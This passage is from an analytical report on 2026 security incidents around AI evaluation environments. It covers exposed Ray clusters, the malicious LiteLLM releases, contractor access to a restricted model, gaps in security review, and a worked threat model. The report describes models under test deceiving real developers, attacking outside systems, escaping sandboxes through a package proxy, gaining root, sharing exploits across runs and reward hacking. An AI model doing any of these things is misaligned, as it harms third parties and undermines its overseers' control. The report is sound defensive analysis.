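By October, the institute was setting a stricter standard, writing that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (UK AISI, 2026). A test that relies on a model's alignment training to protect people outside the test does not meet that standard, however well the virtual machine works.

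### Realism and the people outside the test

The case for live access is that an evaluation should predict what a model could do in an attacker's hands. If a model scores low in a closed test because it could not look up a technique or fetch a tool, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. That mistake could affect many more people than the agents contacted in July. UK AISI also argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed.

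The exercise was meant to compare two cyber ranges, and UK AISI learned about the deception because of a network alert. It has since studied the same behaviour without involving the public. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the evaluation, made for UK AISI, in which Mythos 5 also frequently attacked. In September, UK AISI used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra and found that it made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

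One objection to simulations is that a model may attack only because it has realised that the people in it are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way in simulations, but it had done the same on the live internet. In the original incident, according to iTnews, the agent concluded that GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the exercise, so live access did not ensure that it believed they were real people.

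The researchers also call the model's justifications invalid. In the simulations, it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If they are right, simulations can provide much of the evidence about behaviour that might seem to require the live internet.

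Realism is a stronger reason to leave internet access on when a test measures capability, because the documentation and tools on the live internet are hard to reproduce. But open access can also make the results less reliable. Agents that reuse one another's accounts are no longer making independent attempts, and an agent that spends a day on an unrelated software project reveals little about how difficult the cyber range is. UK AISI could measure what is lost by restricting access if it ran the same models with full access to a copy of the relevant websites and then with only the restricted connection. Testing whether a model can deceive a cautious maintainer would require a human, but UK AISI could recruit someone who agreed to take part.

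## Internal AI tools attacked by people outside the lab

The attackers at OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI were models under test, but people also attack the software that AI developers use internally. Companies left clusters running Ray, a framework for distributing AI workloads, open to the internet, although its maker had designed it for trusted networks. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models, under the real project's name. Members of a private online group reportedly got help from someone at a contractor to access Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

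As far as public evidence shows, only the Mythos case directly involved an AI laboratory. In the attacks on Ray and LiteLLM, the same kind of tool failed at other organisations.

### Ray and the trusted network

Training or testing a large model usually takes more than one machine. Ray splits the work across a group of machines, called a cluster, and runs whatever code its users submit. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the organisations that use it in production, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

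Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could connect to a cluster's dashboard could run code on the cluster. This missing authentication leaves the boundary between the surrounding network and the cluster open.

In 2023, security researchers reported this problem and four others to Anyscale. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, which is CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, still labels it "Disputed", which means that the catalogue's operators have not decided whether the researchers or Anyscale is right.

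Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the lack of a login on Ray's dashboard gives no one extra power, because Ray is built to run code for remote users and anyone who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run anything. Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster and tells users to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. It had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and neglect network security. It still promised to add authentication as a second layer of defence.

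This is a reasonable way to design software, and the catalogue's operators have accepted it in a related case. A security company registered Ray's lack of authentication by default as a separate vulnerability, and the operators rejected the entry. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) states that the entry was rejected because it did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because it conflicted with the existing entry.

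But Anyscale's argument depends on users knowing they have to protect the network themselves. Oligo found ready-made deployment files that made the dashboard accept connections on every network interface, and it criticised Ray's own Kubernetes guide for encouraging users to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job submission feature or the disputed vulnerability.

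### Why scanners missed the problem

Many companies look for vulnerable software with scanners that check installed packages against a vulnerability database. According to Oligo, many scanners ignore disputed entries, and in early 2024 Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, did not list this one. A security team could therefore scan a cluster that anyone on the internet could control and get no warning, even though the vulnerability had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

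OSV has since added the entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, and marks it as disputed. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) point out in *ShadowRay 2.0* that scanners can now detect the vulnerability but cannot recommend a version that fixes it.

A better database entry would solve only part of the problem, because the same version of Ray can be safe behind a firewall and dangerous on the open internet. A list of installed packages looks identical in both cases, so someone has to test whether an outsider can connect.

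In March 2024, after Oligo reported attacks, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a Ray cluster is open to outside connections. According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), the tool can miss an open cluster because a firewall may redirect traffic in ways the tool does not test. It can also flag a cluster that is not vulnerable, because it does not check which program is answering or whether that program requires a login.

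### What the attack counts measure

In the attacks that Oligo reported in March 2024, the intruders mostly used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency. AI clusters suit this because they contain expensive processors. The compromised clusters also held passwords for live databases, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for Slack, Stripe and OpenAI accounts. Some Hugging Face tokens would have let an attacker replace a company's published models, which could have spread the attack to anyone who downloaded them.

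The victims included medical and video analytics companies, as well as educational institutions. Oligo does not name any AI labs among them. The exposed OpenAI tokens belonged to OpenAI's customers, so the exposure does not show that anyone entered OpenAI's own systems.

Oligo writes that the attacks had lasted at least seven months, since September 5, 2023, but its evidence for the starting date is weaker than this suggests. The first mining program it noticed dated from February 2024. A network address linked to that case had begun accepting connections in September, but it could have been open for months before anyone attacked.

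Estimates of the number of affected machines vary even more. Two days after Oligo's report, the internet-scanning company Censys published its own count in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024).

| Date | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo Security | "Thousands" of servers, in hundreds of clusters | Machines that Oligo considered compromised |
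| March 2024 | Censys | 315 hosts | Exposed dashboards, with unknown versions of Ray |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 servers | Exposed servers, including some decoys |

The two figures from 2024 may be compatible. One exposed dashboard can control many machines, so a few hundred dashboards could give attackers access to thousands of servers. Neither company provides enough detail to confirm this.

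The 2025 figures need more caution. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo give both numbers in the same article. They describe the growth since 2024 as tenfold but put the earlier total at only a few thousand, which would make the new total tens of thousands. They had confirmed that only "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or compromised.

Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Honeypots can badly distort such counts. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that a problem in Confluence, a workplace wiki, affected about 4,000 machines, not the 240,000 it seemed to affect. The proportion of honeypots may be quite different for Ray, but 230,000 is clearly not a count of victims.

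The evidence for the 2025 campaign itself is better, because Oligo's researchers could read the attackers' files and the job histories of compromised clusters. The attackers submitted jobs to open dashboards and then used Ray's normal scheduling features to run mining software on every machine in a cluster. They may have been active since September 2024. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed their account on November 5, 2025, and within days the attackers were distributing their software from GitHub.

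Many of the exposed servers belonged to startups and research labs, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. They do not name the labs, and the exposed servers were not necessarily compromised.

### What authentication adds, and what it leaves open

In its March 2024 reply, Anyscale attributed the attacks to users' misconfigured clusters. Its hosted version of Ray was unaffected because it had authentication enabled. This supports Anyscale's claim that Ray can run safely, but also suggests that a login was more useful than the company had acknowledged in 2023.

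The company later conceded in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) that relying on the network was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Ray 2.52.0 introduced a token, a shared secret that every machine and user of a cluster must present. But users had to turn it on, so upgrading alone did not close an open dashboard.

Anyscale is changing the default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. According to earlier documentation, a cluster that someone starts by hand without a token in the first stage still runs unprotected, although it logs a warning. In late November 2026, three years after the researchers' report, the newest version on the Python package registry was 2.60.1, so authentication was not yet on by default for every cluster.

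Attackers had also found a way to reach Ray on machines that were not exposed to the internet. In August 2026, CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page, the page could use the developer's browser to send commands to Ray. Ray did not adequately check where requests came from, so an attack could cross the boundary between a public website and a program on the visitor's own computer.

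Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and that a token would also have stopped the attack. Saglam recommends drawing the network boundary as tightly as possible, because every host and service inside it can in effect submit work to the cluster.

That advice is hard to follow when running evaluations on Ray. Ray is designed for a safe network and trusted code, but an evaluation harness exists partly to run untrusted code. A firewall can keep outsiders out and still leave Ray exposed to the model's own commands, which run inside the firewall.

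A Ray authentication token would help only if the model's code could not read it. Ray normally stores the token in an unencrypted file that any program running under the same user account can read. All machines in the cluster share one token, so code that obtained it on one machine could submit work to the others. An evaluation team would still need to run the model's code in a separate sandbox without access to the token or the cluster's interfaces.

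### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a model gateway, a program that passes requests from other software to AI models. Providers expect requests in different formats. A developer can write every request in one format, and the gateway converts it for the chosen provider, sends it and returns the model's answer. According to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, developers can use LiteLLM to reach hundreds of models.

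The gateway needs a key to identify itself to each provider it uses. This has a security advantage for an evaluation team that compares models from several companies, because the keys can stay in the gateway instead of in each researcher's scripts. But anyone who takes over the gateway can get all the keys at once, run up large bills, or use any restricted models the keys unlock.

On March 24, 2026, the attack group TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the PyPI registry. The code in these versions searched for cloud credentials, server login keys and the configuration files in which developers often store keys for AI models. Paganini reported in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) that it also included tools for moving through Kubernetes clusters and a way to keep access to infected machines.

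The attackers published these releases through LiteLLM's real account, so they did not need to trick anyone with a misspelled or invented name. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had published its malicious package under a name that nobody had registered. The weakness was a supply-chain compromise, and the boundary was between the project's publishing process and every machine that installed the package.

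Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build process, according to VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, a repost of an analysis by the security company Snyk, explains that the attackers first compromised Trivy, then used it to get the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

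LiteLLM was one of several targets in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to the Trivy compromise on March 19. The attackers then targeted npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, they added malicious code to another Python package, telnyx.

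Researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog found the malicious code only in LiteLLM's packages on PyPI and not in the project's GitHub repository, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. Reading the source code on GitHub would therefore not have revealed the problem. Users wrongly assumed that a release under the project's name had been built and published by its developers.

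A package proxy of the kind OpenAI used might not have helped. It would have fetched the malicious release like any other, and might have kept serving its cached copy after PyPI withdrew the original. A team that had pinned an older version would have been safe.

### How long the releases were available, and who was harmed

NHS Digital reports that the releases were uploaded at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, almost exactly three hours later. Snyk also put the window at about three hours. CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026) gives the same starting time but a window of only about 40 minutes. Anyone checking whether they installed a malicious version should use the longer window, since checking a few extra hours of records takes little work.

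The number of victims is harder to estimate. Snyk counted roughly 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day. At that rate, there would have been about 95,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. But these figures include downloads of older, safe versions, and may include many downloads by the same company's build system.

Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gave an early, unconfirmed estimate of around 500,000 stolen credentials. Even an accurate total would not show how many of the credentials still worked or how many the attackers used.

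According to VPNCentral, LiteLLM warned in a notice that any system that had installed or run the malicious versions might have exposed its credentials. An affected team therefore had to delete the package and also replace every key it could reach, potentially including one for each model provider.

The evidence of harm to companies that supply AI laboratories with training data is weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that hackers obtained information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training startup. The report is evidence of a leak at a supplier, but it does not by itself show that the hackers got in through LiteLLM.

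The information from Mercor later helped a different group work out where Anthropic was keeping Claude Mythos Preview, according to Fortune's summary of reporting by Bloomberg.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

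Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did not confirm in this response that the group had used the model.

Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a later bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, came closer to confirming the unauthorised access. It relays that Anthropic had revoked that access and had no other concerns about access control, which implies that someone had gained access. Fortune wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but it was repeating Bloomberg's earlier report, so the two accounts may describe different days.

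The remaining details come from press reports. SiliconANGLE (2026) says Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how the group got in or what it had done before.

According to the person who spoke to Bloomberg, the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity work. People who gain access to a restricted hacking model have an obvious reason to describe their use as harmless. Anthropic's usage records could settle the question if they distinguish the group's requests from the vendor's legitimate ones.

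Bloomberg reported that one member of the group had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor, and that the group then made an "educated guess" about the model's online location from the way Anthropic formatted the addresses of its other models (Hackread, *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*). Information that hackers had taken from Mercor reportedly made the guess easier.

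A company would probably classify its naming conventions as low-sensitivity, since they reveal nothing about customers or a model's design. They became useful here because someone could combine them with a contractor's login. Mercor held Anthropic's naming conventions, so a breach at Mercor may have weakened the security of a system that Anthropic had opened to another supplier.

The assumption about partner access could have failed in two ways. In one, the contractor's login may have worked for a model that its owner had no permission to use. That would be overly broad authorisation across the boundary between the vendor's environment and the restricted model. Anthropic could prevent it by checking permissions separately for each model. A hard-to-guess address would not be an adequate substitute for those checks.

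The contractor may instead have had permission to use Mythos Preview and shared that access with the group. In that case, the permission check would have worked as intended, and the weakness would be an insider's misuse of valid credentials. Tying access to an approved device would make sharing harder, and monitoring could detect unusual use. Bloomberg's report that the group had to guess the model's location fits the first explanation better, because a contractor with permission would presumably have known where to find it.

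## Whether and why security review missed these systems

The published accounts only partly support the idea that the attacks of 2026 happened because AI laboratories leave internal tooling out of security review. Anthropic concedes that its security work missed evaluations. But UK AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it, and OpenAI had placed several controls around its research environment.

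### Four explanations

An incident alone does not show that nobody reviewed the system, because a system can pass a review and still fail. Perhaps nobody reviewed it. Reviewers may have assumed an outdated attacker, such as a less capable model, or assumed the right attacker but missed a flaw that nobody knew about. Or several organisations may each have reviewed their own part, while nobody reviewed the whole system.

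More than one of these can be true of the same system. The organisations involved mostly describe their controls and judgements and rarely mention a review, so many of the entries below are inferences from what they disclosed.

| System | Never reviewed | Reviewed against an outdated attacker | Defeated by an unknown flaw | Divided between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment | Not disclosed, though OpenAI refers to existing security validation | Likely: the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time | Partly: several proxy flaws were new, but the message board needed none | No: OpenAI hosted the proxy itself |
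| Irregular's test environments | Partly: Anthropic admits that its security work missed third-party evaluations | Possible: Anthropic writes that it must change how it models such threats | No: the internet connection was open | Yes: neither company knew about the connection |
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | No: someone had weighed the risk | Yes: AISI made the judgement for earlier models | No: internet access was deliberate | No: UK AISI controlled the network |
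| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No: Hugging Face ran the workers |
| Exposed Ray clusters | Not disclosed by their owners | Not disclosed | No: researchers had reported the missing login in 2023 | Yes: Anyscale left network security to users |
| Systems that installed malicious LiteLLM releases | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Possible: the malicious code was new | Likely: users relied on a publisher that relied on another project's scanner |
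| Claude Mythos Preview at a contractor | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Possible: the reported access ran through a vendor |

The explanation with the clearest support is that security review relied on an outdated view of the attacker, because UK AISI admits this outright. It is also a comfortable explanation for an organisation to give, since it implies that a review was done and the threat changed afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's review of third-party evaluations was outdated or never happened.

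OpenAI's account has a similar gap, because it doesn't say whether anyone had assessed the research environment as a whole, including the package proxy, before the incident. Some testing had taken place, since the company describes its new automated tests as building on existing security validation and red-teaming (authorised attacks on one's own systems). After the incident, it carried out what it calls a deep architectural security assessment of the environment, partly by having its own models search for vulnerabilities.

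The Irregular case shows the division between organisations most clearly. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the laboratories pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, while Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither identifies who should have checked the connection.

### Systems with nothing valuable inside

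A company that chooses what to review by data sensitivity will rank a hacking exercise full of invented companies near the bottom. In July, Anthropic conceded that such an exercise "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing in it is real. It now writes that a capable agent is a substantial threat even in an environment without sensitive information.

Anthropic overlooked evaluations run by third parties despite a serious commitment to strengthening its defences from April 2026. According to Anthropic, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data. Most teams had met their conditions by early summer.

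The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. This was a gap in misuse protection, so it is not direct evidence about security review. But it is another case in which a control Anthropic built for its released models did not cover people using the models for internal work.

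Reviewing the systems with the most valuable data first is a defensible way to use limited staff, because a company can't recall stolen weights. But that rule doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI. The cluster that ran the package proxy gave agents a path to hundreds of secrets and to the company's cloud identity system, so under that rule it should have been reviewed early. Either OpenAI did not apply the rule to research infrastructure, or the review was not enough.

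### Trust in the internal network

Companies have often trusted requests from inside their own network more than requests from outside. At OpenAI, agents benefited from this in a small way on June 12, when a request they sent through the proxy reached the proxy's own internal interface, which answered it. This was another case of server-side request forgery, in which users of the proxy could reach an interface meant for the proxy's own machine.

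Anthropic's April programme required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and it retired some shared services. Until then, some of its services had presumably been accepting unverified requests on the assumption that the internal network was safe. Ray's designers made the same assumption openly when they left Ray's users to protect the network.

However, OpenAI did not trust everything on its internal network. On July 9, its outbound controls stopped an agent that already had root access, and its monitoring detected a port sweep that never left the research environment. But it placed too much trust in one service, which many runs shared and which could itself reach the internet. Reviewers have to trust some shared services, because a sandbox without any could not install packages, but they could have asked how much an agent would gain if that trust were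 misplaced.

### The model as the thing being measured

People who design a test naturally think of the model as its subject. Irregular carried out threat modelling for the exercise that led models to attack a real company's chat application. It says that it and its partners had identified a malicious employee at a medium-sized company as an important risk to test. That work concerned the fictional company in the exercise, and Irregular's account mentions no equivalent analysis of how the exercise itself might affect outsiders.

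Irregular acknowledges the problem in general terms, writing that most security systems protect an organisation from outsiders and sometimes from its own staff, but that few tools protect third parties from an automated insider that can hack. UK AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training not to deceive people.

But laboratories had at least imagined a model as an attacker, since a sandbox is a precaution against whatever runs inside it. Anthropic had used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. When it later ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. The monitors found misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system. The monitors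 may have missed something, but the result suggests that Anthropic's precautions were stronger where it ran the environment itself.

The laboratories seem mainly to have pictured a single model attacking its developer. OpenAI now warns that agents can share discoveries across tasks and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. A reviewer who considered one run at a time could have judged write access to the package proxy harmless, since a lone agent gains little by leaving a note there. The risk came from thousands of runs being able to read each other's notes.

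Anthropic's tests of model behaviour had a related gap. The company says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted scope. It therefore had little basis for predicting what a model would do in an environment broken in that way.

### What researchers needed

These environments were connected to the outside because the research required it. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness because some workloads needed software packages or web pages. Irregular and UK AISI allowed internet access in some tests to make them more realistic.

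The changes after July suggest that OpenAI could do without some of this access, at least for a while. It first blocked workloads in its container environment from all outbound access, then removed the package proxy from that environment. Under its new design, high-risk workloads can use only a cached internet service, and only for specific workflows.

These measures probably delayed some research, though OpenAI doesn't say how much, and a company can accept restrictions for a few weeks after an incident that it could not work with permanently. Even so, a real need for internet access does not explain a lack of review. If anything, the connection needs closer review, because someone has already decided that the system cannot be sealed.

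### Too many environments to check

There is a lot of evaluation code, and it changes quickly. Irregular, which runs thousands of simulations within days, found that checking a fictional company's name once is not enough, because someone may later register a real website under that name. It now plans to repeat the check before each run.

Anthropic's training environments provide the best figures on volume. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them. In April, it froze changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use because of faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer. This was quality control rather than security review,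 but both depend on people having time to examine what an automated system flags.

*Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, a post on the website of the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack, gives the volume of evaluation data as one of its main explanations. It cites a press report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. The post infers that staff concentrated on benchmark scores because they could not look at the runs in detail. This is plausible, but the post is an outsider's commentary.

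There is much less evidence that the code lacked owners. OpenAI's proxy was a commercial product, and staff had a replacement running within hours of taking it offline. Anthropic's training environments had owners, and the company told those owners to test and repair them during the freeze. The CyberGym server that agents used to reach Hugging Face may have been an abandoned research tool, but nobody has publicly identified its owner. Short-lived scripts without an owner may well be a serious problem inside laboratories, but none of the main incidents demonstrates this.

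### Warnings that looked like cheating

Developers have long dealt with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI describes it as a constant problem and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Most of these cases involve finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so it is hard to decide during training which shortcuts count as reward hacking.

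Some of the training cases that OpenAI found after the incident were also security failures. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. Excessive write permission let it cross the boundary between its own workspace and the environment that held the original, and it copied the answer. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which its interface did not allow. It discovered that its browser ran with full administrative rights, and this excessive privilege let it cross the boundary between the browser and the rest of the machine, take control of the machine and change the time.

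Both agents received a reward. Someone who treated these cases as scoring problems would have fixed the two tasks. A security engineer would also have asked what else an agent with the same permissions could change, and whether other environments had the same fault.

OpenAI partly endorses this explanation, writing that agents' behaviour does not always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident and that responders may need help from several specialist teams. Anthropic acted decisively when it saw cheating as a threat to the model. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking.

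This account is weaker because OpenAI's staff also had warnings that were plainly about security, including the forbidden internet access in May and the port sweep in June. Staff may have been less alarmed by these warnings because they were used to seeing cheating, but OpenAI has not said so.

### Monitoring that covered other systems

OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work. This was a sensible place to start because coding agents work on a company's real software. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

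Missing coverage explains less of what happened at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's other monitoring produced alerts on June 27 and July 5, so the company had chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face even without reading the models' reasoning. In Anthropic's case, models reached the internet from Irregular's environments as early as January, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular is known to have noticed before July.

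It is unclear whether anyone did notice. In a September 2 letter, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23. He also asked whether the companies had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. If nobody had that job, the failure was in assigning responsibility, and more monitoring alone would not have fixed it.

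### What frameworks required before July 2026

The best-known guidance on laboratory security focused on the theft of model weights. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, set out 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and proposed five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Under this approach, an evaluation harness matters if someone could use it to reach the weights. An environment with no access to a laboratory's sensitive systems, such as Irregular's, would rank low no matter how much harm a model could do from it.

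The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a wider boundary. Its 2024 profile on secure development practices for generative AI counts evaluating a model as part of developing it. NIST based the profile on general guidance that developers should separate and protect their development and test environments. A laboratory that followed both fully would have included its own harness. But the guidance is voluntary, and it mainly protects the software under development, so it is less useful for preventing harm to third parties.

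Laboratories' frameworks also treat security and harmful model behaviour separately. A version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap from before July 2026 defined the security goal as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, and put ensuring that models do not cause harm on their own under a separate alignment goal. An attack by a model on an outside company through an open network connection involves both. A security team could reasonably have thought that the alignment team was responsible for such an attack, but the alignment team had no control over the network.

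The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with High capability in a dangerous area, and extended this requirement to development only at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's framework tied its security levels to how hard it would be to steal a model's weights. Laboratories could still isolate their tests more strictly, but the frameworks' instructions for security teams were much clearer about theft and release than about testing.

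After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee under the framework. The advisory group assesses whether safeguards are adequate, so it could in principle have examined the evaluation environment earlier. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the group did so.

A laboratory could have met its legal duties with a weak plan for its evaluation environments. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that new laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for doing so. Only California's law was in force in July 2026. It requires the largest developers to report on these risks to a state office, normally every three months. An earlier plan to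 publish the reports was dropped after companies opposed it.

Researchers had already treated evaluation systems as targets, though. UK AISI warned in August 2025 that a sandboxed agent might attack the harness process, and in March 2026 it released a benchmark for container escapes. Singh and colleagues built their threat model around attacks on the test apparatus and its evidence, drawing on older work on isolation and monitoring in cyber ranges. Their central rule is that a claim about a system is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. By that rule, a claim that Irregular's exercises were contained was no stronger than the evidence that their network was closed, and neither company had verified that it was.

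The idea was therefore available before July 2026. People who build or study tests had written most of the work on it, and the frameworks that guided security teams largely did not include it.

### How common the omission is

The public evidence consists of post-mortems from organisations that had incidents and chose to disclose them. It cannot show what share of evaluation systems go without review, because organisations that reviewed theirs and had no trouble had no reason to publish. It also excludes organisations that missed an incident or did not disclose it.

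Incidents came to light partly because people started looking. Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, and OpenAI learned of its own case at Irregular after Anthropic's search. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered that case and UK AISI's incident, which both became public on August 4. UK AISI found its incident through its own monitoring, but the others might have stayed unknown for much longer if no one had looked. Companies can also be slow to disclose incidents they know about. According to Transformer, OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to reveal that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results on GitHub, against instructions.

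The available rates don't measure how often security review missed these systems. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 simulations counts harmful runs, and one unreviewed environment can host thousands of harmless runs. Anthropic's figure of over 10% comes from training environments at a single company and includes faults unrelated to security. But Anthropic also found that models used misconfigurations without harming outsiders, which suggests that such faults are more common than the published attacks.

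Outside investigators have not yet supplied the missing information. METR limited the investigation at OpenAI to the period from June 26 to July 13 and concentrated on how the agents behaved, so it did not cover what an OpenAI team had noticed in May. Casar's letter lists further questions he considers unanswered, including whether anyone had warned Anthropic of such an incident and how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

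The organisations in these cases are also unusual in that they run some of the most capable models with safeguards off and employ security staff who can reconstruct an attack. A smaller company that tests a weaker model may have reviewed its systems even less and avoided an incident only because its model could not exploit the opening.

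## A threat model of one benchmark run, worked through

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether its next model can break into computers. It buys 100 capture-the-flag exercises from an evaluation vendor and has the model attempt each one 100 times with safeguards off, for 10,000 runs in total. Most of the exercises run on the laboratory's research cluster, and the vendor hosts the rest. The sandboxes have no direct internet connection and get their software through a package proxy. This hypothetical set-up combines features of the environments at OpenAI and Irregular.

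### Assets, actors and boundaries

The laboratory has to protect:

- access to the unreleased model
- the hidden strings and the scoring code
- the credentials that the harness, the scheduler and the package proxy hold
- the container images from which later runs will start
- the scores and logs, which will influence how the laboratory releases the model
- outside companies and people that code in a run could reach

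Five actors could cause harm. An outsider starts with whatever the laboratory exposes to the internet. A dataset's author chooses the contents of files that the harness will open. The vendor controls the exercises and part of the network, and could cause harm by mistake. An insider has a valid login. The evaluated model can run commands in its sandbox, and the laboratory should assume that the model will gain full administrative rights there. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, makes the same assumption regardless of why an agent is hostile.

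Inside the laboratory, data flows much as in the Inspect run described earlier. Trust boundaries separate the sandbox from the host, the package proxy and the harness process. There are also boundaries where task files and images come in and where staff open the logs. The vendor's exercises add another, because the model's commands go from the laboratory to the vendor's network and the results come back.

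*SideKernel* treats the sandbox's boundary with the host separately from its boundary with the network. At the host boundary, the only threat is that code in the sandbox attacks the machine underneath. At the network boundary, that code can attack outside systems, and hostile content can also come in. Protecting one boundary does little to protect the other. At UK AISI, for example, every agent stayed inside its virtual machine while some attacked people online.

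### A threat in six parts

To record each threat in the same form, the laboratory can use a notation from Singh and colleagues:

`τ = (α, π, B_viol, X_target, Y_impact, V_ctrl)`

- `τ` (tau) is one threat.
- `α` (alpha) is the actor, with its goal, knowledge and capabilities.
- `π` (pi) is the path that the attack takes.
- `B_viol` is the boundary that the attack violates.
- `X_target` is the component that the attack targets.
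- `Y_impact` is the consequence.
- `V_ctrl` is a record of the control, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains.

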